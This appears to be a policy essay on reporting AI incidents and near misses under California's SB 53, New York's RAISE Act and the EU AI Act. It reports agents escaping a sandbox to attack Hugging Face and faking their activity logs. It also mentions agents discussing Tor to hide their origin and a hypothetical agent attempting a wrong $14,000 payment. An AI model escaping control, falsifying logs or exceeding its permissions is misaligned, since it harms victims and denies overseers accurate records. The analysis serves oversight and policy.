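Even an organisation with its own security staff may be unable to identify an agent's owner. When Hugging Face disclosed its breach, it said that unknown AI models were responsible. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), citing an OpenAI security engineer, reports that OpenAI's staff learned from this disclosure that their models had broken out. The outsider's report reached the right developer, but only after the attack and because Hugging Face had made it public.

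The owner of a small website can usually see a username, some text and the internet address from which each request came. About half the usernames on DseWiki suggested a link with OpenAI, such as "OAIResearchMar26", but anyone can choose such a name. Much of the activity came from addresses belonging to Microsoft's Azure cloud service, which OpenAI sometimes uses, but so do many other companies. The researchers considered the later visits by OpenAI employees stronger evidence, but these came too late to help the moderator on 2 June.

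Microsoft could have looked up which customer was using an address at a given time, and OpenAI could have matched the address to a particular test. The simplest way to let bystanders use this knowledge is for AI developers to publish the addresses their agents use, as search engines do for the programs that index the web. A site owner could then enter an address and a time on a web page and learn whether the visitor was a company's agent, even if the site was a wiki running twenty-year-old software.

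A list of addresses would fail if an agent sent its traffic through someone else's computer, and the agents on DseWiki discussed using Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. A digital signature on each request would be harder to fake than a username, and it could include the developer's name and a code for the particular run. The company's own network should add the signature, because an agent trying to hide cannot be relied on to identify itself.

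Agents that run on customers' own computers raise a privacy problem, because a customer may not want every website to know who they are. A random code that only the developer can connect to an account would let a site owner complain without learning the customer's name. Models that anyone can download are the hardest case, because whoever runs one can remove the signature. A missing signature would therefore not show that a visitor is human or that no AI company made the model.

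The bystander also needs an address to write to and someone there who will answer. OpenAI could have investigated a complaint that gave a run code and a time, but not one about "spam from Azure". If a public list of addresses had covered agents under test as well as products, the moderator could have made a complaint with those details on 2 June.

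## Where the public can report AI near misses and what the law requires

Someone who uses an AI agent knows which company supplied it, while a wiki moderator may not know whose agent is editing his site. Suppose a woman in Fresno, California, asks an agent to pay her $140 electricity bill, and it instead tries to send $14,000 from her savings to an account she has never used. Her bank flags the payment as possible fraud, blocks it and texts her. She has lost nothing, but she wants somebody to fix the fault before a customer of a less careful bank loses money.

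### Five places to send one report

The simplest choice is the developer's feedback form. California requires companies that release the largest models to publish a way for people to contact them, according to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the state's AI safety law. That requirement does not oblige them to reply. Only the developer can open the session log and see why the agent chose that account, but it has no duty to publish what it finds.

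Editors at the AI Incident Database would read her report and, if they accepted it, publish an entry. Their rules allow reports of "near harm". But the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (2025) notes that independent databases rely mainly on news stories and other published accounts, and a payment that never went through would not make the news. She would probably have to post about it herself first and then submit the link. Few near misses reach the database, so *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) is close to right that these databases do not track them, although this one's rules allow it.

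The OECD's monitor collects news stories automatically, so her near miss would appear there only if a news outlet covered it. It would then count as a hazard under the OECD's definitions.

She could also complain to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which does not resolve individual cases but keeps complaints in a database that law-enforcement agencies can search. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau would forward her complaint to the bank, but the bank was the only company that acted correctly.

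Lastly, members of the public can confidentially report a "critical safety incident" to the state of California through a portal linked from *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, a web page of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES).

| Channel | Who reads the report | What the public sees | Whether she hears back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's form | Company staff or software | Whatever the company chooses to publish | If the company chooses |
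| AI Incident Database | Editors | An entry, if they accept it | She can look for the entry |
| OECD monitor | Software that collects news | An entry, if the news covers it | No |
| FTC | FTC and law-enforcement staff | Totals, and sometimes complaints released on request | Not about the outcome |
| California's portal | OES staff, if they choose to | At most, part of a yearly summary | The law requires no reply |

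### What counts under California's SB 53

The portal exists because of the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). The law took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

The text of the reporting section, reproduced by Counsel Stack, a legal research site, requires four pieces of information in every report: the date, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, a short plain description, and whether it involved a developer's internal use of a model. The woman in Fresno can easily supply the date and the description. A bystander like the moderator of DseWiki could not have known whether the agents on his site were in internal use. The reasons are the hardest part, because only four kinds of event qualify:

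- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) without permission, or alters or steals them, and this leads to death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm
- developers or users lose control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk

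A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause the destruction or loss of more than $1 billion of property. The model must also contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping its developer's or user's control, or acting without meaningful human supervision in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as theft.

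An agent that empties a savings account might therefore be doing the kind of thing that qualifies, but on far too small a scale. If it took $14,000 from each person, it would have to take money from more than 71,400 people in a single incident to qualify, and their banks would have to let the payments through.

Only the category about deception can include a near miss, since the other three require harm. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, late amendments to the bill limited some categories to events that "actually result in harm" and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening of the bill to technology industry lobbying.

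### Deadlines, summaries and the missing figures

A company that has trained or started training a frontier model must report a critical safety incident to OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also send OES summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months.

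OES must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review reports from the public. Both kinds of report are exempt from California's public records law, so a journalist could not obtain the Fresno report the way Gizmodo obtained complaints about ChatGPT from the FTC. From 2027, OES must give the legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. The Fresno incident will not be included if OES does not review the report about it.

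The first of these yearly reports is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, so there are no official figures yet on how many people have used the portal. The yearly reports may not include that number, because they cover incidents reviewed rather than reports received. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said in August 2026 that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with the law.

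### Why the Hugging Face breach fell below the threshold

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 to find the answers to a hacking test. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from launching cyberattacks. The agents found a previously unknown flaw in the one service that linked the test environment to the outside, and took more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. About 700 agents joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

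Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at OES, told an Assembly hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. An OES spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. Neither of them explained in these remarks which part of the definition the breach failed to meet.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) applies each part of the definition to the breach. Three categories require harm, and the breach fits none of them because it killed or injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. To fall under the category about deception, the breach would have to meet three conditions at once.

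The first condition is that the models used deceptive techniques against OpenAI. In July, Arnold and Llerena thought this was arguable, because nobody had said publicly whether the agents tried to hide what they were doing. Late in August, METR and Redwood Research, two AI research organisations that OpenAI had allowed to investigate, reported that agents had faked parts of their activity logs. This makes the condition much easier to meet, but Snow gave his answer before the report came out.

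The breach must also have happened outside a test designed to produce the behaviour. KQED reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and their reading fits the wording better because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking in a closed environment, not to make models deceive OpenAI or attack a real company.

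The remaining condition, a materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to meet. It could be argued that agents able to break into a company unaided are a step towards a billion-dollar attack, but also that nearly every improvement in AI is such a step and that this attack did limited damage. OES's conclusion is therefore defensible, but the state would have needed a detailed report from OpenAI to be confident of it. Arnold and Llerena object that this is circular, because the definition requires someone to know beforehand the facts that a report is meant to supply.

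Hugging Face could have filed a report through the public portal because it was the victim, not the developer. But the same definition applies to reports from the public, and OES would not have been required to read the report.

### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it gives large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The shorter deadline does not help with near misses, because New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident exactly as California does, as Arnold and Llerena point out. The version that New York's legislature passed in 2025 was broader, covering events such as a model acting on its own or a critical failure of controls if they gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". Lawmakers dropped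 that wording when they brought the act into line with California's law.

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. A model is presumed to have systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act) |
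|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of frontier models | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
| What counts | Four kinds of critical safety incident | The same four | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law |
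| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Near misses | Only some cases of deception | Only some cases of deception | Not on their own |

The EU's voluntary code of practice for these companies goes further than the act. It sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks, and lists data on near misses among the details to include in a report on a related serious incident. OpenAI notified the EU about the Hugging Face breach, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance. The company's home state had not required such a notice.

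This does not settle whether OpenAI had to send it. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026) reports that some lawyers think the act's research exemption covers this sort of testing.

None of these laws would require a developer to report the blocked payment in Fresno. In the EU, anyone who believes a company has broken the AI Act can complain to a national authority, but a company whose agent tries to pay the wrong account has not necessarily broken it.

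### Proposals to include near misses

GovAI's brief, which Zaheed Kara published on 18 September 2026, recommends that mandatory reporting cover near misses and events during training, testing and internal use. Those two changes would have prevented most of the argument about the Hugging Face breach.

The brief also calls for independent investigations of the most serious cases. OpenAI let METR and Redwood examine only 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregularities in May. The investigators agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. An investigator with legal powers would not need to accept these limits.

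Kara's other recommendations cover the steps before and after an investigation. Developers would have to make their agents easier to identify and keep specified data so that evidence is available when requested. They would also have to plan repairs, regulators would check that the repairs had been made, and other companies would learn the lessons. To encourage early and candid reports, governments would test "safe harbour" arrangements, which protect a company from some penalties for what it discloses.

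California is moving in a similar direction. After the breach, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). *Executive Order N-9-26* (Governor of California, 2026) asked officials for advice on widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include a range of loss-of-control incidents. Their recommendations, summarised in November, include more incident reporting and a power for the state to order an emergency shutdown (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). If the legislature widens the definition, the public will be able to report more kinds of incidents, because the portal uses the same term.

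A wider definition would still miss many agents. In their memo on the RAISE Act, Matias and Zhang argue that a threshold based on computing power is a poor guide to how risky an agent is. They would instead consider how independently the agent acts, where people use it and which tools it controls. An agent with access to a savings account can do the same damage whether the model behind it took 10²⁴ or 10²⁶ operations to train.

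Matias and Zhang are also concerned about models that anyone can download. If the woman's agent ran on such a model on her own laptop, the company that trained it would have no log of the payment and no way to learn about it. They therefore want reporting to cover the whole chain of companies that turn a model into a product. Developers' monitoring would also miss a computer worm that was powered by downloadable models and adapted as it spread from device to device. Researchers at the University of Toronto showed in June 2026 that such a worm is possible.

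In their memo, Matias and Zhang also argue that reinforcement learning gives models an incentive to mislead the people who test them or investigate incidents, and that scientists lack reliable ways to prevent this. An agent's explanation of why it chose the wrong bank account is therefore poor evidence.

AI has no public register that accepts near-miss reports from anyone and publishes them. Shrishak's proposal for confidential reporting would cover insiders. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology has come closer to proposing such a register, with a national system that would combine mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports. A register built on that plan could publish a short, anonymous entry for each near miss, giving the product, its version, what the agent tried to do and what stopped it. Recording what stopped it would be especially useful. If banks stopped 40 wrong payments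 and the agents' own safeguards stopped none, developers would know that their products were relying on the banks' checks.

### Objections and replies

Overload is the most practical objection. If one in 10,000 of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users filed one report a year, there would be 90,000 reports, more than the 78,000 complaints that overwhelmed the US road safety regulator's single screener in 2014. Spending ten minutes on each would take 15,000 hours, or about nine people working 1,600 hours a year. Spending four more hours on each of the most promising 5% would take another 18,000 hours, or 11 people. A company with 900 million users can afford a staff of 20, but an agency that receives the reports without a budget for them cannot. Filters reduce the work but lose some true reports.

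The objection that reporting burdens developers is weaker if the report is short. Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice first and details later, when engineers are no longer busy dealing with the event. They would also let companies combine and anonymise reports of less urgent cases.

The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* objects on principle, praising SB 53 for focusing on demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical harms and noting that the field has no agreed standards for dangerous behaviour. The lack of standards is a real problem, and Matias and Zhang also expect reporting to be unreliable until someone develops them. But near misses are actual events, as when the agent in Fresno tried to send the money. If the law covers only losses, the fault will be reported later, by someone who has already been harmed.

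Developers may fear that reporting a near miss gives a future plaintiff evidence that they knew about the danger. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes protecting companies from liability that arises from taking part, much as US aviation waives some penalties for pilots who report. The public loses little from this protection in a true near miss, since nobody has an injury to sue over. The protection would not be worth granting if it still applied after the company had failed to fix the fault and a customer had lost money. The person who reports may also be at risk, because many banks forbid customers to share their login details, and some may treat giving them to an AI agent as a breach.

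A register could also leak security details. An entry that explained how a web page had tricked an agent into changing the payee would help thieves repeat the attack. The register could publish the type of failure at once and hold back the method until the developer had fixed the flaw. SB 53, by contrast, keeps every report secret. Arnold and Llerena accept that some details are dangerous, but point out that outside experts analysed the Hugging Face breach in public and asked many of the most useful questions about it.

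In the Fresno case, a public report would add to what the developer knows. The bank knows that it blocked a suspicious payment, but may not know that an AI agent attempted it. The developer's log records a failed transfer that looks like any other declined payment. Only the customer knows that she asked for something else. Some reports will repeat what a company has already found, but a regulator can still use them to check whether the company disclosed it.

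### Staff, logs and the power to demand a fix

A government body that received her report would first need a reader who understands how agents handle payments. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, treats sorting incident information as one of the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. The state currently has no duty to sort the public's reports. Requiring OES to read each report and answer the reporter within, say, 30 days would be a modest change, and it would show people that filing a second report is worth the trouble.

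The reader would then need the developer's logs. With the customer's consent, the developer could hand over the record of her session, which would show whether the agent had misread the bill, followed an instruction hidden on a web page or invented the account number. A search of other sessions could give a failure rate by showing how many payments the agent had made and how often it had tried to pay an account the user had never used before. SB 53 does not give OES access to these logs. The law requires little more than a date and a summary even from developers, and Arnold and Llerena argue that agencies need investigative powers to get the rest.

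Finally, the body would need the power to order a fix. SB 53 allows OES to pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but not to order fixes. The emergency shutdown power in the November recommendations would not help here, since no official would switch off a widely used model over one blocked payment. An order to make the agent ask the customer before it pays anyone new would be more useful. The European Commission has had stronger powers since August 2026. It can inspect general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026).

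American car regulation already has the intermediate steps. A regulator of AI agents with the road safety agency's powers could ask the developer for its payment logs, order it to add the confirmation step, and request the logs again six months later to see whether the wrong payments had stopped.
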